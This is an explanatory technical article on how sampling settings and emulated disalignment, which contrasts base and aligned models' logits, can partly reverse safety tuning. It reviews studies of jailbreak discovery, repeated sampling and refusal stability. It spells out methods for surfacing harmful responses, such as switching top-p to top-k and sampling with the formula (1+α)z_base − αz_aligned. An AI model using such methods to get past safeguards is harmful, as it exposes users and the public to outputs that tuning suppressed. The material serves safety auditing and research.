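# Reversing alignment at inference time: sampling settings and the contrast between base and aligned models

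## Base models, aligned models and how the next token is chosen

A large language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Developers usually make one in two steps. Pretraining on a very large body of writing produces a base model, which continues any text in a plausible way. Further training on example answers and human preferences produces an aligned model, which is meant to give helpful answers and refuse harmful requests. The two models share an architecture, but their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are different, so they give different probabilities. The aligned model is far more likely to refuse harmful requests that the base model would often have complied with.

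Someone who runs the model can partly undo this shift without rewriting the prompt or changing the weights. One way is to change the sampling settings, the rules by which software picks from the probabilities. *Emulated Disalignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses another, running a base model and its aligned version side by side and combining their probabilities to reverse the shift. Both techniques can be used to attack models or to audit them for rare failures.

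### From scores to a token

Language models read and write tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The vocabulary is fixed and typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each token. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

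Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so an early token can affect everything after it. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) calculate in their tutorial *The Token Not Taken* that, with 50,000 tokens to choose from, a 20-token continuation can take about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ forms. They also stress that the randomness comes from how tokens are picked, since the model computes the same logits every time given the same weights, text and numerical conditions.

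Their toy example has four tokens with logits 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, which softmax converts to probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Rounding aside, softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, even if its logit is negative, because an exponential is always positive. A model's support, meaning the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero, therefore contains every possible response unless a further rule excludes some.

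The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers work with the log-probability, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the response, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. An outcome with probability 1 has a log-probability of zero, and less likely outcomes have more negative values.

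### The sampling settings

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same reply under fixed conditions. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, and three common settings change these probabilities before the draw.

Temperature is a number $T$ that divides the logits:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The same operation raises each original probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. Higher values flatten the distribution, and as $T$ falls towards zero the result approaches greedy decoding. With the logits of the toy example, the probabilities are:

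| Token | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Token 2 | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Token 3 | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Token 4 | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The order of the tokens stays the same at every temperature. Only the gaps change.

Top-k and top-p cut the distribution off. Top-k keeps the $k$ likeliest tokens. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, goes down the list from the likeliest token and stops as soon as the total probability reaches $p$. Both then discard the rest and rescale what remains. If $S$ is the set of tokens kept, then

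$$\tilde p_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j} \ \text{ for } i \in S, \qquad \tilde p_i = 0 \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

In the toy example at temperature 1, top-k with $k = 2$ leaves two tokens with probabilities of 0.759 and 0.241, while top-p with $p = 0.9$ keeps three. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which proposed top-p, argues that no single $k$ suits every context. A small $k$ makes text bland when many continuations are suitable, while a large $k$ lets in unsuitable tokens when few are suitable, and rescaling then raises the probabilities of those unsuitable tokens. Top-p keeps more tokens when the model is less confident.

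These rules matter for safety tests because they make some responses impossible. A harmful opening outside the kept set cannot occur under that setting, even though the model still gives it some probability. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, therefore treat a test as a combination of model, prompt, decoding strategy and judge. They criticise the field for testing mostly with greedy decoding when deployed systems generally sample. How much the settings change the behaviour of real aligned models has to be measured.

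### How tuning produces an aligned model

A base model has learned to continue text, and it continues a harmful request as it would any other text. Plausible continuations may include help, a refusal or a further question.

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual first remedy. Developers train the model to imitate example dialogues in which an assistant answers well. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then works from comparisons. People see two responses to one prompt and choose the better, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the language model to earn a high predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as

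$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the one that supervised fine-tuning produced and sometimes the base model. The last term is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,]$$

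In words, it is the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities over responses drawn from the tuned model. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference. Developers use this penalty because the reward model is reliable only for responses like those it was trained on, and because a model trained to maximize reward without it may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

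Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$ and minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

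where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training thus makes the preferred response likelier relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline for each. The log-ratios in this formula are what lets researchers read a pair of models as an implicit reward.

Current pipelines combine these methods. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained its open model family of the same name, with up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining and two shorter stages of continued training, followed by supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, producing the base model took about 47 days and tuning it took about nine. The team released the checkpoints from each stage, so anyone can compare the model before and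 after tuning. Leading commercial developers use the same order. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, post-training followed pretraining and aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the company's published constitution for its models. A "helpful-only" version without safeguards also existed during training.

In this work, "base model" is a relative term for a model that comes before the safety tuning in question. The Olmo team put instruction data into the later part of its base training, so even that base model was trained on assistant-style text. Zhou and colleagues used Alpaca, a model tuned to follow instructions but without safety guidelines, as one of their base models.

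### A three-token example

Suppose a user sends a request that the model should refuse, and the model can begin its reply in only three ways: by refusing, by complying, or with something neutral that commits it to neither. The numbers below are invented.

| First token | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Comply | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Neutral opening | 0.50 | 0.02 |

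With greedy decoding, the base model always gives a neutral opening and the aligned model always refuses. When sampled at temperature 1, the aligned model begins to comply in about one reply in a hundred. Tuning has reduced the probability of a compliant opening by a factor of 40, to about 0.01, but a tester who reads a single greedy reply cannot tell that probability from zero.

The KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model is

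$$0.97 \ln \tfrac{0.97}{0.10} + 0.01 \ln \tfrac{0.01}{0.40} + 0.02 \ln \tfrac{0.02}{0.50} \approx 2.10$$

The KL divergence is about 2.86 with the models' roles exchanged, so it depends on which model comes first. An aligned model that refused with probability 1 would have a divergence of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30, from the base model, only slightly more than 2.10. A penalty on KL divergence therefore does little by itself to preserve the last few percent of unwanted openings, and an auditor cannot tell from a modest value for the whole distribution whether they are still there.

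### What an outsider can control

Users differ in how much of this process they can control. Almost every user controls the prompt, and most published attacks look for a wording that makes the model more likely to comply. Changing the sampling settings affects only how software turns logits into a token, not the prompt or the logits themselves.

Access to the full token probabilities gives the most freedom because it allows any sampling rule, including one that mixes two models. Emulated disalignment needs the probabilities for the whole vocabulary from two models that share it. People who download open-weight models have this access, but commercial services have been narrowing it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, requests to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error if they set temperature, top-p or top-k. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*,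 a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reproduces an error message saying that reasoning models do not support log-probabilities.

### How studies score harmfulness

Sampling experiments produce far more replies than people can read, so researchers score them with automatic judges. A judge is a classifier or a second language model that takes in the reply, usually together with the request, and returns a verdict or a score. The failure rate for a prompt is the probability that the judge marks a sampled reply as showing the unwanted behaviour, so a different judge may give a different rate.

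Two scoring tools can give very different rates of harm for the same replies. Zhou and colleagues used OpenAI-Moderation, which scores the reply alone, and Llama-Guard, which scores it as an answer to the request. They gave the Llama-2 base model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that told it to be malicious. On harmful queries from one dataset, OpenAI-Moderation marked 17.7 percent of the model's replies as harmful, and Llama-Guard marked 44.7 percent. Both figures may be correct, since a sentence can be harmless by itself but harmful as an answer, and the two tools use different guidelines. Rates from the two tools therefore can't be compared directly.

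Judges also make errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked four of them against 6,642 human labels on replies from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack, and found them on average only slightly better than chance. On replies from Llama-3.1-8B, one judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, at ranking harmful replies above harmless ones, where guessing scores 0.5. Sometimes all the judges agreed and were wrong. The sample was hard because people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged. It therefore mostly lacked the easy refusals that fill an ordinary test, as well as harmful replies that that judge had missed.

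Other checks look better. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), people marked 136 of 300 replies as unsafe and GPT-4o marked 150, although similar totals can hide disagreement about individual replies. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges do better on explicit violence than on unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance.

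Repeated sampling makes it more likely that a judge will wrongly flag at least one reply to a prompt. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred, and its errors are independent, a hundred harmless replies have a 63 percent chance of containing at least one flag. A study that counts a prompt as broken after a single flag would therefore count many failed attacks as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes this problem with best-of-N, an attack that samples up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest success rate of all the attacks by the judge's raw count, but the lowest after correction for false positives. Garbled text can also cause judge errors, which matters directly for experiments at high temperatures.

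### Removed or made unlikely

According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns what it knows in pretraining, and later training mainly teaches it a format and a style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their tuned versions on judgments such as whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The models' internal representations of the text largely fit the hypothesis, but their answers changed considerably with tuning. In the two models whose intermediate checkpoints he could study, the change in answers to the question of who wrote the text came from weights in the early layers, so tuning had done more than adjust the output. Those experiments concern judgments about texts, and refusals may behave differently. When an aligned model declines a request that its base model would have answered, has tuning removed the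 base model's behaviour or only made it unlikely?

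## What changing temperature, top-p and top-k does to an aligned model

Sampling settings only adjust the probabilities the aligned model already assigns, so the three-token example can show most of their effects. In that example, the aligned model refuses with probability 0.97, opens neutrally with probability 0.02 and complies with probability 0.01.

### The arithmetic on three tokens

A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results. The aligned model then complies with probability

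$$\frac{\sqrt{0.01}}{\sqrt{0.97}+\sqrt{0.02}+\sqrt{0.01}} \approx \frac{0.1}{1.226} \approx 0.082$$

Compliance has become about eight times as likely. Top-p with $p = 0.9$ instead makes compliance impossible, because the refusal alone holds more than 0.9 of the probability and top-p discards every other opening. Top-k with $k = 3$ keeps the three most likely openings however unevenly the model spreads its probability, so compliance stays at 1 percent.

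| Model and setting | Refuse | Neutral | Comply | At least one "comply" in 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned, temperature 0.6 | 99.8% | 0.15% | 0.05% | 5% |
| Aligned, temperature 1 | 97% | 2% | 1% | 63% |
| Aligned, temperature 2 | 80.3% | 11.5% | 8.2% | over 99.9% |
| Aligned, temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Aligned, temperature 1, top-k 3 | 97% | 2% | 1% | 63% |
| Aligned, temperature 2, top-p 0.9 | 87.4% | 12.6% | 0 | 0 |
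| Base, temperature 1 | 10% | 50% | 40% | over 99.9% |

The row with both temperature 2 and top-p is for software that applies temperature first. The refusal and the neutral opening then have a combined probability of 91.8 percent, which meets the top-p limit of 0.9, so compliance is excluded again. At temperature 2.5 their combined probability is only 88.3 percent, and compliance returns at 11.7 percent. Temperature alone changes probabilities smoothly, but when top-p is also used, a small change in temperature can take a response from impossible to fairly common.

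### Why flattening does not restore the base model

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends on the gap between their logits, and temperature divides that gap:

$$\log \frac{p_i(T)}{p_j(T)} = \frac{z_i - z_j}{T}$$

The left-hand side is the log-odds of token $i$ against token $j$, which are positive when $i$ is more likely. In the aligned model, the log-odds of compliance against refusal are $\ln(0.01/0.97)$, or about −4.57. A temperature of 2 brings them to −2.29 and a temperature of 10 to −0.46. In the base model they are +1.39, so compliance is more likely than refusal. Raising the temperature moves the aligned model's log-odds toward zero, where the two openings are equally likely, but no positive temperature moves them past zero, so compliance never becomes more likely than refusal. Top-p and top-k don't change the order either, since they only remove the least likely tokens.

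Raising the temperature makes the less likely behaviour more common, so it increases refusals on harmful prompts that the model already usually complies with. By the formula, if compliance has a probability of 0.9 and refusal 0.1, a temperature of 2 lowers compliance to 0.75.

Base and tuned models can assign very different probabilities even on a harmless task. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to pick a digit from 0 to 9 with equal probability and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the answer. The base model of Olmo 3 7B gave every digit between 5.7 and 13.6 percent, with 4 slightly ahead of 3. The version tuned for reasoning gave 69.4 percent to 3 and 0.02 percent to 1. Applying temperature 2 to the tuned model's figures would lower 3 to about 40 percent and raise 1 to only 0.7 percent. At any temperature, 3 would stay ahead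 of 4, unlike in the base model. In further tests, the team raised the temperature as high as 10, but the samples still failed statistical tests for the requested distribution, and more replies were malformed.

Malformed text is a general problem at high temperatures, but the three-token example doesn't show it because it leaves out the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose that 100,000 unsuitable tokens share a total probability of 0.001, taken from the refusal's probability. Each has a probability of $10^{-8}$, so its weight at temperature 2 is the square root, $10^{-4}$. Together these tokens have a weight of 10, against about 1.2 for the three sensible openings. The model would then begin with an unsuitable token 89 percent of the time and comply only 0.9 percent of the time, slightly less often than at temperature 1.

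Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. At the model's default top-p of 0.9, their detector flagged 70.5 percent of completions as degenerate at temperature 1.5 and 99.97 percent at temperature 2. They got coherent text at those temperatures only by replacing top-p with a truncation rule that adapts better to flat distributions. The effect of a high temperature on refusals therefore depends heavily on the truncation rule used with it.

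### Many tries at the same prompt

A behaviour that is rare in a single reply may be close to certain over many. If each try shows it independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one occurrence in $N$ tries is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

With $p = 0.01$, this gives 9.6 percent for 10 tries, 63 percent for 100 and 99.3 percent for 500.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected one greedy reply and 10,000 samples at temperature 1 for each of 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. They added no attack wording to the requests, and an automatic judge scored the replies. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

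| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Drawing more samples also changed the models' ranking. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B when the team drew few samples, but to more requests after about 1,000 samples.

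Judge errors also build up over so many samples. A false-positive rate of one in 10,000 would alone produce about 63 percent, nearly the whole figure for Qwen2.5. Olmo 3's figure of 17.9 percent suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, because a false-positive rate above about one in 50,000, if it were the same for every model, would alone have produced a higher figure. The judge may still have made more errors on some models' replies than on others'.

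The compounding formula applies to a single prompt and can be badly wrong when used with an average failure rate over many prompts. Suppose the average is 1 percent. If every prompt fails 1 percent of the time, 100 tries per prompt will cause at least one failure on about 63 percent of the prompts. But if one prompt in a hundred always fails and the rest never do, 100 tries per prompt will cause failures on only 1 percent of them.

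Real sets of prompts lie somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. If its two parameters are $a$ and $b$, the share of prompts that are still unbroken after many tries is approximately

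$$\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\, N^{-a}$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. This share falls as a power of $N$, much more slowly than the exponential fall for a single prompt. With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 9.9$, for instance, the average failure rate is again 1 percent, but 100 tries break only about 22 percent of the prompts. A small $a$ means that many prompts have a failure rate very near zero, and these hold out longest. The spread also affects comparisons between attacks. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes random surface changes to a request did worse than a rival on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

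### The jailbreak oracle study

Ordinary sampling mostly produces the most likely responses, so Lin and colleagues also searched for unlikely ones. They define a "jailbreak oracle" as a procedure that takes a model, a prompt and a decoding strategy, and determines whether any harmful response has a probability above a set threshold. Their program approximates this oracle by starting with ordinary sampling. If that finds no harmful response, the program explores less likely continuations, using a judge's scores to choose which ones to pursue.

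The team ran it on eight open models, with between 4 and 72 billion parameters, and 128 harmful requests from two public benchmarks. Each search had ten minutes. The discovery rate is the share of requests for which a method found a harmful response, and the comparison method is plain sampling that processes the same number of tokens. These are the rates under the models' default settings:

| Model | Plain sampling | Search |
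|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 91.4% | 95.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.0% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 24.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 14.1% | 21.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 14.1% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 10.9% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.7% | 7.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 3.9% | 7.0% |

The number of successful requests varied far more from model to model than between the search and sampling. For six of the eight models, the search succeeded on only three to five more requests than sampling did. The difference was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, where sampling succeeded on 15 requests and the search on 31.

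The search made a larger difference for requests that an attack had already reworded. On one set of these prompts, Llama 3.1 gave a harmful reply to 25 percent under greedy decoding, and the search found one for 39 percent. On another set, the figures for Qwen 3 were 13 and 47 percent. Attacks that seem to fail when judged by a single greedy reply have therefore often made harmful responses reachable.

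Changing the sampling settings had the largest effect. Llama 3.1 8B uses top-p by default, and switching to top-k raised its discovery rate from 24.2 percent to more than 90 percent for every value of $k$ in the test. However, a model hardened with latent adversarial training complied with only 2.3 percent of requests. When a model is confident in refusing, top-p leaves few other tokens, as in the three-token example, while top-k always keeps $k$ tokens. Under the default settings, Llama 3.1 8B had on average about 2.3 tokens to choose from at each step of the search, which allows about 22 million different 20-token responses. Ten tokens at each step would allow $10^{20}$.

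For 30 of the 128 requests, Lin and colleagues' search found no harmful response from Llama 3.1 8B under the default settings but found one under every alternative. They see this as support for an earlier hypothesis that alignment training overfits to a model's default decoding settings. The pattern could also arise without overfitting, because the default top-p rule removes response openings that looser settings keep.

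### What a discovered response tells an auditor

These discovery rates can be much higher than the failure rates in normal use. A search that finds a harmful response proves only that the response is possible under the given settings, and a user who samples normally may almost never see it.

The likelihood threshold does little to close this gap, because it is relative. For a response of $n$ tokens, it is

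$$\tau(n) = \varepsilon \cdot L_n$$

where $L_n$ is the expected probability of the first $n$ tokens of a typical response. The main experiments set $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-4}$, which Lin and colleagues describe as corresponding to jailbreaks that may appear once in 10,000 generations. That does not follow for a single response, since a typical long response is itself very improbable. If the model gives each token of a typical response a probability of 0.9, a 100-token response has a probability of about $2.7 \times 10^{-5}$. The threshold is then $2.7 \times 10^{-9}$, and a response that only just meets it would appear about once in 380 million generations.

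The choice of baseline probably makes the threshold even more lenient. Lin and colleagues estimated $L_n$ from replies to harmless prompts, and such replies vary more than refusals do. In tests by Howard and colleagues, 87 of 91 refusals by Qwen2.5 7B to harmful prompts opened with the same few words. A baseline estimated from the model's own refusals would tend to be higher, so fewer harmful responses would pass.

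The total failure rate may also be much higher than the probability of the one response that the search returned, because a request can have an enormous number of harmful responses and their probabilities add up. The threshold therefore gives no practically useful upper or lower limit on the failure rate. It does affect what the search finds. For Llama 3.1 8B, the discovery rate was 12.5 percent with $\varepsilon = 1$ and 31.3 percent with $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$.

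Many searches ran out of time. For Llama 3.1 8B under default settings, 69.5 percent timed out and 24.2 percent succeeded, so the program completed its search and found nothing for only 8 of the 128 requests. For the 70-billion-parameter version, 41.4 percent timed out. The success rates are therefore lower bounds on what a longer search would find. The timeouts also weaken the result about the 30 requests that seemed safe under default settings, since at most 8 of them can have passed a complete search.

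The measured discovery rate also depends on the judge. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues compare judges on Llama 2 7B and report discovery rates between 35 and 70 percent, compared with 7.0 percent in the main results. They chose the judge with the highest rate, which may select for leniency as much as accuracy.

Even so, the high rate under top-k is unlikely to come from the search method alone. Angell and colleagues used no search and still drew a harmful reply from Llama 3.1 8B for 74 percent of their requests, though they used different requests and a different judge, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable. A determined user could draw 10,000 ordinary samples, and if a harmful reply appears among them, the total probability of such replies is usually around one in 10,000 or more. This model therefore still seems able to comply with most harmful requests, and for many of them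 compliance is not vanishingly rare.

### How consistently models refuse

Howard and colleagues measured how often refusals fail in ordinary sampling as the temperature changes. They tested seven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families on 2,650 prompts, about half of which a model should refuse. They noted which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten replies to each prompt at three temperatures. Three automatic judges voted on whether each reply was a refusal. The figures below are averages over models, and those in the middle column are also averaged over the three sets of prompts. Ranges are in brackets.

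| Temperature | Greedy refusals that remained refusals | Refused prompts with at least one coherent non-refusal in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.8% (94.0–99.7) | 11.4% (3.2–17.2) |
| 1.5 | 95.1% (90.6–98.6) | 16.1% (5.9–25.8) |
| 2 | 91.9% (84.0–97.9) | 23.2% (14.5–38.2) |

Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 thus lowered the refusal rate by about five percentage points on average. This drop is meaningful but much smaller than the eightfold rise in the three-token example might suggest. A model can word a refusal in many ways, so a sample that departs from the most likely wording is often still a refusal. For Qwen2.5 7B, the team found that 43 percent of samples at temperature 2 departed from the greedy opening of the refusal within four tokens, but about half of these still used refusal wording.

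Failures are also spread unevenly over prompts. If every prompt had the same 3.2 percent chance of a non-refusal at temperature 1, ten tries would have produced at least one non-refusal for about 28 percent of prompts. The actual figure was 11.4 percent, so a minority of prompts accounts for most of the failures.

Some of the prompts in this study were harmless ones that the model had refused out of excessive caution, so a non-refusal is not necessarily harmful and can be an improvement. For prompts that the models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, between 0.7 and 1.4 percent of samples at temperature 2 were harmful. In a check of 50 replies against human labels, most of the human readers agreed with the judges on each of the 25 replies the judges had called non-refusals, which suggests that the judges did not inflate the count.

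At the temperatures people normally use, the effects are smaller and less regular. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts, at four temperatures from 0 to 1 with five random seeds at each, and with top-p and top-k turned off. A judge labelled each of the 70,080 replies as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. A prompt "flipped" if its five replies at one temperature did not all get the same label.

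| Model | Flips at temperature 0 | Flips at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |

The change is statistically clear, but it is small by another of Larsen's measures. The average share of a prompt's replies that received its most common label fell from 97.7 to 94.2 percent. More importantly, compliance did not rise with inconsistency. The rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent. He suggests that less coherent replies may explain this, in which case the low rate would be weak evidence about safety.

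Much of the instability came from requests where the right answer is disputable. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89 percent of the 112 requests about copyrighted material were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of their 20 replies agreed, compared with none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. Some of the rest depends on how replies are classified. Across all temperatures and seeds, 24.9 percent of prompts flipped, but counting partial compliance as refusal lowered this to 11.4 percent.

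The flips at temperature 0 probably arise in part from small rounding differences on the hardware, which can change the top-ranked token. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text across all five greedy runs for 73.4 percent of prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6 percent. The judge also added noise, giving conflicting labels to identical replies for nine of the 154 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 repeated itself exactly. Commercial services also vary at temperature 0. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent harmless questions ten times each to two Anthropic models. The replies matched exactly in 98.5 percent of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 58.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

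In their main experiments, Monteuuis and colleagues found little clear effect of temperature on attack success. They ran four published attacks against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, varying the temperature of the model under attack between 0 and 1. Success rates moved by at most 18 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Varying the temperature of the judge moved them by as much as 54 points. The study compared seeds on only ten prompts, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the lack of a consistent direction fits the arithmetic of log-odds. Attack prompts are chosen because they often work, and when a model is already more likely to comply than refuse, a higher temperature makes refusal more common.

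## How the difference between the two models becomes a sampling rule

Comparing the aligned model's probabilities with the base model's shows which responses tuning made less likely, information that temperature, top-p and top-k don't use. In the three-token example, tuning multiplied the probability of refusing by 9.7, that of a neutral opening by 0.04 and that of complying by 0.025. At its simplest setting, emulated disalignment divides the base model's probabilities by these factors and rescales the results. The formula comes from the standard description of tuning as maximizing reward under a KL penalty.

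### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt $x$ and let the base model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ be the reference. The model that best meets the developers' goal, expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the base model, has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

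where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Putting this expression in place of $r$ turns the developers' goal into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every model $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the only maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

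The best possible tuned model takes the base model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, and rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. If one response has a reward higher than another's by $\beta$, tuning multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this result as a Bayesian update. The base model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the tuned model is the posterior. The result does not depend on what a response consists of, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an agent's entire trajectory instead of a single reply.

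### The implicit reward

Developers rarely publish their reward models, but anyone with both language models can work backwards from them. The implicit reward is

$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

If the aligned model is at the optimum, this equals the developers' reward divided by $\beta$, minus $\log Z(x)$. The $\log Z(x)$ term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it does not affect how those responses compare. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a term that depends on the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal model. But because $\log Z(x)$ can vary between prompts, implicit rewards cannot be compared across prompts. For example, two harmful responses to different prompts may have implicit rewards of −3 and −1 even if they had the same reward in training.

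In the three-token example, the implicit reward is 2.27 for refusing, −3.22 for a neutral opening and −3.69 for complying.

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, point out that this interpretation applies to any tuned model, even one trained without reinforcement learning. If $\hat r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is 1, the formula for the optimum multiplies the base probability by the ratio of aligned to base probability, which gives back the aligned model exactly. Every tuned model is therefore the optimum for its own implicit reward. Because this is an identity, it doesn't show whether the implicit reward matches what the developers intended, which depends on how training went.

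### Reversing the sign

Zhou and colleagues imagine a second round of training that starts from the base model and makes the implicit reward as low as possible, again under a KL penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,-\alpha\, \hat r(x,y)\,] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\alpha$ is the amplification strength. This is the same problem as before, with $-\alpha \hat r$ as the reward and a $\beta$ of 1, so its solution has the same form:

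$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(-\alpha\, \hat r(x,y)\big) \;=\; \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The symbol $\propto$ means the right-hand side still has to be rescaled to sum to one. The second round of training is unnecessary because its result depends only on probabilities the two existing models already provide. Samples from this distribution emulate a model that was never trained, hence the name.

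For whole responses, every step is exact, provided that responses have a maximum length and that both models give each of them a probability above zero. The derivation does not assume that the original training reached its optimum, because the implicit reward comes from the finished models. The approximation enters only when software uses the formula. Rescaling would mean summing over every possible response, and there are far too many. Software therefore applies the formula to one token at a time, which only approximates the distribution over whole responses. In terms of logits, it samples from

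$$\mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\, z_{\text{base}} - \alpha\, z_{\text{aligned}}\big)$$

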